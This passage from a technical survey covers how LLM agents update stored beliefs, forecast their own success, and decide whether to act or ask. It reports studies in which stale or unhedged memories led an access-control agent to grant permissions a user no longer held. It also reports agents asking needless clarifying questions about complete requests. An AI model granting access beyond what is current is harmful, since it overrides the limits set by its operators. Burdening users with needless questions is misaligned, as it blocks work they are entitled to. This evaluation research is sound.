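Adding fixed steps also causes problems near the ends of the scale. From 0.95, a supporting fact followed by a contradiction gives 1.00 and then 0.80, while the reverse order gives 0.75 and then 0.85. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent evidence makes no difference. Three supporting facts also raise an opinion from 0.70 to 1.00, or complete certainty, whereas three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise it to 0.98 under Bayes' rule.

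The likelihood ratios here are invented, and an agent would have to estimate them. If a language model supplies them, they may be no better calibrated than its stated confidence. A firm could instead estimate some from its records, for instance by counting how often the carrier reported a delay before late deliveries and before on-time ones. Choosing even a rough ratio requires considering what the agent had already heard, while using a fixed step does not.

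### Keeping rival conclusions

Hindsight's rule adjusts the confidence of one opinion. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing the alternatives to that opinion as well. In its example, an agent's calls to an online service keep timing out. If the agent stores only "the service failed", it will stop calling the service and never find out that a temporary limit on requests caused the timeouts. The paper's system, BeliefMem, would store both explanations, each with a probability, and give both to the agent when it next considers using the service.

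A new explanation starts with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Supporting evidence then raises it by a formula called noisy-OR:

$$p' = \min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

A language model sets $\Delta$, the strength of the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance to establish the claim, so it also counts repeated evidence as new. If $\Delta$ is about 0.58, the carrier's report raises confidence in "late" from 0.70 to 0.875, as it does under Bayes' rule, but the forwarded copy raises it again to 0.95.

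BeliefMem handles contradictions even more crudely. When an observation supports a different conclusion about the same matter, the old conclusion's probability drops to 0.25, whether it rested on one rumour or twenty delivery records. In the example, the tracking page would cut "late" to 0.25 and add "on time" at 0.7 or more. If another colleague then forwarded the carrier's old email, "late" would rise back to 0.69 and "on time" would fall to 0.25. Liao and colleagues criticise ordinary memory systems for letting the latest observation reverse a conclusion in this way, though BeliefMem at least keeps the less probable conclusion available. The paper also states that the stored values are scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities.

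These tests, unlike those of Hindsight, include versions of the system with parts removed. The table gives results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text, and LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The LoCoMo score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Version | ALFWorld, tasks completed | LoCoMo score |
|---|---|---|
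| Full system | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All conclusions kept, probabilities hidden | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the likeliest conclusion kept | 28.7% | 22.6 |
| Mem0, an ordinary memory system | 39.8% | 35.2 |

On ALFWorld, most of the benefit came from keeping the alternatives, and showing their probabilities added a smaller gain. On LoCoMo, the probabilities mattered more. But the version that kept one conclusion did much worse than Mem0, which also stores single conclusions. Removing the alternatives from a system built around them evidently lowered its performance further, so the 31-point drop on ALFWorld overstates what an ordinary system loses by storing one conclusion.

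The full system's lead on ALFWorld over its closest rival, ReadAgent (54.0%), is also fragile. BeliefMem completed 59.9% of the test tasks with a memory built from 1,500 recorded tasks, 53.3% with 2,000, and 58.7% with 3,000. The dip at 2,000 has no obvious cause, so a difference of a few points may be noise.

### Withdrawing an inference

When the purchasing agent learns that a claim is wrong, it also has to reconsider whatever it inferred from that claim. Computer scientists worked on this long before language models. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, stores each belief with its justifications. A justification lists the beliefs that have to be "in", meaning currently accepted, and may also list beliefs that have to be "out". If $I_j$ and $O_j$ are these two lists for justification $j$, then a belief is in when at least one of its justifications satisfies

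$$I_j \subseteq \text{In} \quad\text{and}\quad O_j \cap \text{In} = \emptyset$$

where In is the set of accepted beliefs. Marta's inference that Halden's office is closed requires "nobody answered the phone from 2 to 5 March" to be in and "somebody at Halden has answered since" to be out. Suppose the agent also inferred from the closed office that nobody can redirect order 118. If somebody answers on 6 March, the closed office goes out, and the claim about redirecting the order goes out with it. If the agent had also read a closure notice on Halden's website, that would be a separate justification, and both claims would stay in.

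A belief that is out may still be true. Somebody may have answered Halden's phone at home while the office was closed. The agent has only lost its reason to believe that the office is closed, and it can accept the claim again if it finds a new reason.

Doyle's system also requires non-circular support. This would help an agent that reads its own notes. If it writes "the supplier is late" on Monday, reads the note on Tuesday and writes "confirmed: the supplier is late", the Tuesday note adds no evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what an agent relied on, argues for similar links. It treats a stored memory as evidence with an origin, a history of revisions, conditions under which it holds, and effects on later decisions.

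Truth maintenance has two drawbacks for the purchasing agent. It marks each belief as either in or out, so it can't record that a belief is probably true. It also works only if somebody has recorded the justifications, and many connections between claims are never stated in a conversation. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such cases. In one of them, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later asks for help recovering from a broken leg, without ever saying that they have stopped cycling.

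The benchmark has 400 scenarios with three questions each. For the cyclist, one question asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the user rides every day and asks for a maintenance plan. The third asks for a commute plan for the week. The systems tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best system answered 55.2% of all questions correctly. Systems often retrieved the newer information but failed to act on it.

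Some of the scenarios are debatable, which may lower the scores a little. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the benchmark treats this as a sign that the user no longer lives there. The user could equally be on holiday, so an agent might reasonably ask before changing its records. The cyclist may also ride again after a few months. Marking that belief as no longer held, so that it can be restored later, suits the case better than deleting the memory.

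Replacing old information with new is a cruder solution. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which compares several memory systems, describes Hindsight's method as a "newest-wins merge". This is sensible for an address or a job, but the Hindsight paper illustrates it with an agent whose profile changes from "born in Colorado" to "born in Texas". A birthplace doesn't change, so being newer doesn't make a statement about it more likely to be right. The merged profile also doesn't record that the two statements conflicted.

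### When an old remark becomes a current fact

A memory system can't replace an outdated claim if it receives no information about the change. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into short stored facts. Early in each test conversation, somebody mentions that Alice has become an administrator of a computer system, and the conversation then moves to other topics. Later, her permission drops to that of a viewer. An access-control agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the stored memory and decides whether to grant requests on her behalf.

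When the conversation included the correction, both products updated their records, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests per product. When the correction happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem. Kwon reports that the agent granted every request above Alice's real permission, so these percentages mostly reflect how many such requests the test contained.

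LangMem's record included the words "last week", which became misleading once the week in which they were written ended. The mem0 record gave an approximate date for the promotion. Neither record included the date when someone last checked her permission, which the agent needed.

To find out what the agent was responding to, Kwon put the false claim that Alice was an administrator directly into the prompt, using various wordings, and ran five models on 72 decisions each. The table gives the percentage of wrong grants.

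| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Attributed to "a user" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| "Reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 81% recurs because a model that believed the claim completely would wrongly grant that share of requests. Attribution substantially lowered the share wrongly granted for only one model, while "probably" made a large difference for all five. "Reportedly" had almost no effect, although it signals to a careful reader that the writer is passing on someone else's claim. In a reversed test, where a plain but false statement gave Alice too low a permission, all three models tested refused her legitimate requests, so the models weren't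 simply inclined to say yes.

A label such as "unverified" beside the stored fact was less effective than a hedge within it. In another test, the label lowered wrong grants from 77% to 18% for Sonnet and to 33% for Haiku, but only to 71% for Llama, and it made no difference for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. When the memory was correct, the label led Haiku to refer 74% of decisions to a person, even though Haiku had everything it needed to decide. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped all wrong grants, but only because every model then referred every decision. Kwon's explanation is that models take account of doubt within a claim but overlook it in a separate label. The results fit this explanation, although the tests also differed in their exact wording.

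Giving the models a second source worked much better. In a separate test, three models could compare the memory with a directory of current permissions, and all three made the right decision every time without referring any cases. Kwon built the directory to be correct, so the test shows how useful a reliable second source is, but it doesn't show how an agent copes when two doubtful sources disagree. The purchasing agent could use the tracking page in the same way.

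### How far the evidence goes

These results come from one independent author and small, constructed scenarios. The main test used only four conversations per condition and one model to make the decisions. All five models ran at temperature 0, meaning they always picked the most probable token, so repeating a scenario adds almost no information. Kwon therefore presents the rates as exact descriptions of these scenarios, not as estimates of how often such errors happen in practice.

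The title's claim that memory products manufacture confidence also needs qualifying. Kwon used five remarks to measure how often the products drop hedges, but none of the five contains a hedge. One, for example, is the casual "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday". Better evidence comes from a short test of another product, Zep, on twelve invented people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it turned "rumor has it" into one for 11 of the 12, and it dropped the attribution from a claim for all 12.

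The outdated promotion also does not show whether the product lost a hedge or missed an update. If the original speaker was certain and correct, a record without a hedge was accurate when the product wrote it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes checking whether the conversation justified a memory when the system stored it. This check would catch the purchasing agent's note that "the supplier is late", because Marta's colleague had only written "probably". It would pass the record of Alice's promotion, which became false later, so an agent also needs to recheck claims after storing them.

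Keeping the original text makes both checks easier. *Eywa* (2026) describes a memory system that saves the raw conversation before a language model derives any facts from it, so that someone can later compare the facts with the conversation.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Kwon's study. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduces a benchmark with a similar aim, based on 50 conversation histories. It presents the same claim in two memories, one that keeps the conditions attached to the claim's source and one that drops them, and tests whether the difference leads an agent to take unauthorized actions. This is a more controlled test than Kwon's of whether losing the source does harm.

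In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as booking a meeting room. When an outdated note was the only information available, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. When the prompt also contained the current room from a calendar, the three larger models ignored the old note, and the smallest followed it 19% of the time.

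Hu and Ramachandran then changed the note's features one at a time and in combination. Giving it a more official source raised the share of decisions that followed it by only 11 to 14 points, which agrees with Kwon's finding that the source has little influence. Dating the outdated note later than the calendar entry had a much larger effect on the bigger models, raising that share by 52 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 56 points in the largest. A difference of one day was enough. The larger models read the dates correctly, so their mistake was to treat the newer date as proof that the note was current.

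These models are small, and the calendar entry was fixed text in the prompt, not a tool the model could call. But the result suggests how ordinary maintenance could cause errors. If a program rewrites the purchasing agent's notes every night and stamps them with that night's date, a claim from January will look newer than last week's delivery record. In the same study, all four models were almost always right when the conflict between the note and the calendar was resolved before they saw it. A program can resolve such conflicts for the purchasing agent only if each rewritten note keeps its original date and the date of its last check changes only when somebody has checked the claim.

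## Predicting success over many steps and deciding whether to act

A note with the right date helps the purchasing agent get one step right, but replacing a late order takes many steps. The agent has to read the contract, check the tracking page, find another supplier, compare prices, place a new order and cancel the old one. Before it starts, and again before it cancels anything, it needs to estimate how likely the whole task is to succeed.

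If a task has twenty independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all twenty succeed is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. This is a useful warning about long tasks, but it assumes that a single error ruins the task and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of error at the others. Neither assumption is usually true of agents.

### Why the simple product misleads

An agent that notices an error can often correct it. Suppose the purchasing agent detects 80% of its failed steps and retries each detected failure once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with a probability of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and all twenty succeed 79% of the time.

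Errors also tend to occur together. If the agent misreads which order Marta means, every later step that uses the order number will be wrong. At one extreme, all twenty steps succeed or fail together, and the task succeeds 95% of the time. At the other, exactly one step fails on every run, each step is equally likely to be the one that fails, and the task never succeeds. Each step succeeds 95% of the time in both cases, so if the agent can't repair errors, that rate is compatible with any success rate for the task from 0 to 95%.

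An exact product does exist, but it uses different probabilities. Let $\lambda_t$ be the chance that step $t$ fails when all earlier steps have succeeded. If no error can be repaired, the chance $R$ that a task of $T$ steps succeeds is

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\lambda_t)$$

The survey of agent uncertainty by Lin and colleagues shows how far $1-\lambda_t$ can be from the step's ordinary success rate $p_t$:

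$$(1-\lambda_t) - p_t = \rho_t \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R_{t-1}}{R_{t-1}}}$$

Here $R_{t-1}$ is the chance of reaching step $t$ without an error, and $\rho_t$ is the correlation between succeeding at step $t$ and having made no earlier error. Suppose 40% of runs are still free of errors, the next step succeeds 95% of the time overall, and the correlation is only 0.1. In the error-free runs, that step succeeds 97.7% of the time, so the risk of an error is 2.3%, less than half the 5% used in the simple product.

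Lin and colleagues measured this correlation on the household tasks of ALFWorld and found that it was positive for both models they tested. Beyond the first few steps, the simple product underestimated how many runs were still free of errors. On chains of questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, where it was barely distinguishable from zero. The difference makes sense because an agent in a household task acts on the results of its earlier actions.

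If errors at different steps are positively correlated, multiplying the confidences for each step gives too low an estimate of overall success. So when the product of an agent's stated confidences is far above its real success rate, the agent was probably too confident at the individual steps, and correlated errors are unlikely to be the cause.

### Calibration for a step and for a whole task

A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task. Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for trajectories. Step-level calibration is ordinary calibration applied to the agent's confidence that a single step will achieve its own goal.

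Now let $\hat{R}(h_t)$ be a forecast that the whole task will succeed, based on the history $h_t$ up to step $t$, and let $Y$ be 1 if it does. Trajectory-level calibration requires, at every step $t$ separately,

$$\Pr\big(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r\big) = r$$

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. One toss decides whether each of an agent's two steps succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole task, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, 50% confidence in each is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the task always fails.

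Confidence needs to be checked at every step separately because underconfidence at one step can cancel overconfidence at another when the steps are combined. Lin and colleagues ran four models for up to 50 steps and found that combining the steps hid overconfidence late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Checking calibration separately at each stage takes a lot of data, because we can only use runs that reach step 40 to check the forecasts made there. Those runs may also be unusual, since easy tasks tend to finish sooner.

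### How well agents forecast their own success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. In its first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 short Python problems and estimated their chance of solving each one before trying. The researchers switched reasoning off so that the models could not solve a problem before estimating. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the problems they could solve. Overconfidence fell with general ability among the Claude models, but not among the Llama and GPT models.

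The second experiment added money by offering a model nine contracts in turn, each for one Python problem, which the model could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. Half of the problems were within the model's ability, so the expected profit was zero whether it accepted every contract or declined them all. The model kept its earlier contracts and results in context, and the researchers ran 512 of these sequences.

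GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. It had some of that ability from the start, but made little use of it while accepting nearly every contract.

No model's average forecast fell to the correct 50%, even though the prompt told models to treat each accepted failure as a sign of overconfidence. The choice of problems should also have helped, because Barkan and colleagues built the original sequences from 271 problems that every tested model solved and 193 that every one failed. With no borderline cases, a model could choose well by judging how hard a problem was in general, without any information about its own abilities.

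The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their forecasts. Each model tended to accept contracts when its confidence was above some threshold and decline them otherwise. The poor decisions therefore came mainly from inflated forecasts, which a developer can measure and correct.

In the third experiment, ten model setups worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Most models' forecasts did not improve as the models became familiar with a task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Even after submitting a solution, only four of the ten were significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures than they had been at the first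 step.

The Sonnet models' forecasts improved at first. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which made those tasks easier to tell apart from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and late in the runs it separated the two groups less well than at the start. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

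Agents that can ask the user a question are overconfident too. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five models on household tasks, online shopping and simulated websites, and prompted them for their confidence in three ways. GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step exceeded its success rate with every prompt and on every set of tasks, and its calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. The other four models were also overconfident throughout.

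### Learning when to hand a task over

An agent that can pass a task to a stronger system needs only a yes-or-no prediction of whether it can do the task itself. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or delegate it. Without this training, Qwen3 4B chose to solve all 722 problems in a programming test, although its single attempts were right only 68% of the time.

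To create the training labels, Yang and colleagues had each model answer every question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model when its choice matched the label. On mathematics, this training raised Qwen3 4B's score for choosing correctly (an F1 averaged over the two choices) from 0.51 to 0.80.

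Training directly on the bare labels was much less successful because it damaged the ability the model was supposed to judge. Across six models, those trained this way kept an average of 34% of their original mathematics performance, whereas those trained with reinforcement learning kept about all of it. When Qwen3 4B used its trained choices to decide which mathematics questions to send to a much larger model, overall accuracy was 80%, compared with 69% for the small model alone and 72% when the same number of questions were sent at random.

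The mathematics label is too lenient for an agent that gets only one attempt. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one right answer in five is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, so the question would usually be labelled as one to solve even though the model gets it wrong four times out of five. All of these tests used single problems, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to tasks with many steps.

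The study also bears on whether models have privileged access to their own abilities. On the programming problems, the trained models' choices followed their own success rates more closely than the success rates of another model, OLMoE. The choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success after controlling for OLMoE's, and 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success after controlling for the model's own. This hints at such access, but OLMoE is a different kind of model, and its success is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for a Qwen model. A fairer test would train another model on the same labels and check whether it predicts Qwen's success equally well.

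### Reading confidence from the whole trajectory

An agent's last answer can look certain even if the agent struggled to reach it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) therefore estimates the chance of success from the whole trajectory. The developer first runs the agent on a few hundred tasks, saves the probability of every token it generates, and records whether each task succeeded.

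A program then reduces each run to 48 numbers. Some describe how the token probabilities change from one step to the next, and others how much they vary within a step. The rest cover facts such as the number of steps, along with details of the first and last steps, which often reveal a bad start or an uncertain finish. A formula with the same form as a simple probe turns these numbers into a confidence score, and training adjusts the formula's weights to make the score match the recorded outcomes.

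One version also sets many weights to zero, which helps when there are few runs to learn from. With 100 to 400 runs, this simple formula had lower errors than neural networks given the same probabilities, and its errors varied less.

The table compares that version with two other methods on three sets of questions, which the agent answered using tools. The last set, Humanity's Last Exam, is extremely difficult.

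| Method | SimpleQA, ECE | AUROC | GPQA, ECE | AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam, ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities at the last step, with temperature adjusted | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Whole trajectory | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam fell sharply, but the AUROC hardly changed. The method mostly learned that the agent usually fails on these questions. Temperature scaling cannot make that correction, because raising the temperature moves a confidence of 90% toward 50% but never below it. A fairer comparison would be with recalibration to the observed success rates. On GPQA, the trajectory helped separate successes from failures, which no remapping of the last step's confidence could have done.

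The main drawback for the purchasing agent is that Zhang and colleagues score runs only after they finish. Their method could stop a doubtful report from reaching Marta, but not a cancellation made halfway through a run. They suggest applying it to unfinished runs as well. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

### Training on the eventual outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains the agent itself to predict during a task whether it will succeed. Damani and colleagues' Brier reward scores a model's confidence in a single answer. Hathidara applies the same kind of reward to every step, but compares each confidence with the final outcome of the run. This removes the need to judge whether each step was correct, which is often unclear when a task has many good solutions.

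In training on live tasks, the agent attempts each task six times and states at every step its confidence $c$ that the attempt will succeed. Once an attempt ends, all of its steps receive the same outcome $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The main reward for confidence is

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. If the agent gave a confidence of 0.8 at the first step of each attempt, the reward is 0.96 for the two successes and 0.36 for the four failures, an average of 0.56. A confidence of 0.33 each time would have averaged 0.78, the highest possible for a constant forecast. The training algorithm compares each step's reward with the group average and makes better-than-average outputs more likely. It also rewards success at the task and, to a small extent, confidences that are not all at 0 or 1.

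Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5 7B on recorded runs. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on the text game TextWorld, and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Step number and output length explain part of this gain. Failed runs tend to last longer, so a program given only those two numbers can predict failure. Such a program reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 on the same tests, better than the trained agent on the first two. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and output length, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

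Matsnev found an even clearer case of the same problem. With one of the three prompts, the product of GPT-5.1's confidences at each step predicted success on ALFWorld with an AUROC of 0.91. Replacing the confidences with random numbers worked just as well, at 0.92, because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every extra step. (Matsnev's formula takes a geometric mean, which should largely correct for length, but the reported calibration errors fit a plain product.) Anyone testing an agent's forecasts should therefore compare them with a forecast based on the step number alone.

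Training on live ALFWorld tasks lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. The AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. It rose by 0.02 for an agent trained only to print its confidence in the right format. These gains are modest, and Hathidara ran each version only once.

The trained agent mostly learned to recognise at the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. For the purchasing agent, similar training could help decide at the start which orders to hand to Marta, but would be less likely to reveal when the agent had made a mistake on an order it usually handles well.

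### When to act and when to ask

A good forecast still doesn't determine what the agent should do, because that depends on what success and failure are worth. Suppose the purchasing agent is considering whether to cancel order 118 and buy elsewhere. If the order really would have come too late, cancelling gains the firm $G$, and if it would have come on time, cancelling loses $L$. Doing nothing counts as zero. If $p$ is the probability that cancelling is right, it is worthwhile when

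$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

This is the answer-or-abstain threshold, extended to a gain of any size. With $G = 1$ and $L = 9$, the agent should cancel only if $p$ is above 0.9. An agent that states a probability of 0.95 will cancel, expecting to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. If only 70% of such decisions are right, its average gain is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.

The agent could also phone Halden, which would reduce its payoff by 0.2. If the call settles whether to cancel, the agent cancels in the 70% of cases where that is right and does nothing in the others, for an average payoff of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

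| Choice | Average result if $p$ were 0.95, as stated | Average result at the true $p$ of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel at once | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then decide | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Asking is the best choice in both columns. An agent that compares all three choices would therefore ask in spite of its overconfidence. More generally, a question that costs $k$ and settles the matter is worth asking when

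$$\frac{k}{G} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{L}$$

The call is not worth making below this range, because cancelling is too unlikely to be correct, or above it, because the risk of a mistake is too small. With the earlier figures, the range runs from 0.2 to about 0.978. The threshold of 0.9 applies only to an agent that cannot ask. An agent that considers asking would call at a stated confidence of 0.95, which protects the firm if that confidence is too high, but at 0.99 it would still cancel without calling.

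The firm can correct that error by using the agent's past decisions to recalibrate its confidence. Showing that an agent is reliable enough to act alone takes more evidence. An agent that is right exactly 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 29 correct decisions in a row, so even a perfect record must cover about 29 similar cases to be good evidence that $p$ is above 0.9.

### Actions that cannot be undone

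Two runs with the same chance of failure can call for different decisions. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. They compare the expected value $U$ of intervening, for example by asking, with that of carrying on:

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervene}, h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t]$$

An intervention is worthwhile if this difference outweighs the intervention's drawbacks. You can't tell that from the chance of failure alone. If the agent has already cancelled the wrong order and Halden won't reinstate it, failure is certain, but asking whether to cancel no longer helps. The agent should tell Marta what happened so that she can limit the damage.

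A reversible action can lower the threshold for acting even if the forecast doesn't improve. Suppose Halden lets the firm put an order on hold for a day, and a justified hold gains 1 while an unnecessary one loses 0.5. The agent then needs a confidence of only 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. It may be able to settle the question by checking the tracking page the next day.

Stopping partway can be costly as well, which the simple rule leaves out when it counts doing nothing as zero. Suppose the agent has already ordered replacement goods and now doubts whether it should cancel the original order. If it stops, the firm may pay for both. With a cost of $S$ for stopping, continuing is better when

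$$p > \frac{L - S}{G + L}$$

With $G = 1$, $L = 9$ and $S = 3$, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Once the agent has placed the new order, cancelling can be the better choice even at a confidence too low to have justified starting. The agent should therefore ask before the first step that is hard to reverse. The evidence on forecasts also supports asking early, since Hathidara's trained agent was best at judging tasks from the outset and the Claude Sonnet models' forecasts got worse late in the work.

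### The cost of too many questions

Asking about everything can cost more than it saves. For a small order of printer paper that the firm can return, a mistake might cost only 0.1. If the agent is 70% sure, a question prevents an average loss of 0.03 but costs 0.2, so the agent should place the order without asking. Even on a larger task with a gain of 1, five questions at 0.2 each would use up the whole gain.

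To decide when to ask, the agent also needs to know why it is unsure. If it reports only one confidence score, Marta can't tell a difficult task from an incomplete request. Matsnev's method has the agent report two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how much the request leaves unspecified. If the second is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification.

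Matsnev tested this on household and shopping tasks after removing details from half of the requests, such as the color of a shirt or where to put a mug. The table gives the percentage of incomplete and complete requests that each model asked about, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Household, incomplete | Household, complete | Shopping, incomplete | Shopping, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
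| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 3 | 11 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93 | 66 | 70 | 58 |
| GLM-4.7 | 61 | 23 | 83 | 39 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 74 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 30 | 26 | 84 |

On household tasks, every model asked about incomplete requests more often than complete ones. GPT-5.1 rarely asked about complete requests but failed to ask about half of the incomplete ones. DeepSeek asked about nearly all of the incomplete requests, but also about two thirds of the complete ones. On shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked more often about complete requests than incomplete ones, possibly because detailed requests are harder to match with the products on sale and the models mistook that difficulty for missing information.

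The average F1 score was 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for agents that reported a single confidence. However, an agent that asked a question about every request would score 0.67, because half the requests were incomplete. F1 hardly penalises needless questions here, so it is a poor measure of how much an agent would bother its users.

The new method's effect on task success varied by model. On these household tasks, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 36% with the simplest prompt to 46% with the new method, but DeepSeek's fell from 54% to 23%. Averaged over all models and tasks, success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev argues that estimating uncertainty leaves the model less room to reason about the task. That is plausible, but with at most 2,500 runs per method, the small average drop could be chance.

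Needless questions can also make the useful ones less valuable. The call in the cancellation example was worth 0.5 because the answer settled the matter. Suppose the agent asks Marta instead, with the same 0.2 deducted for asking, and she answers correctly 90% of the time. Cancelling only when she agrees then gives an average of 0.63 − 0.03 × 9 − 0.2 = 0.16. If she gets so many messages that she starts approving them without reading and is right only 80% of the time, the average falls to 0.56 − 0.06 × 9 − 0.2 = −0.18, and the firm would do better if the agent neither asked nor cancelled.
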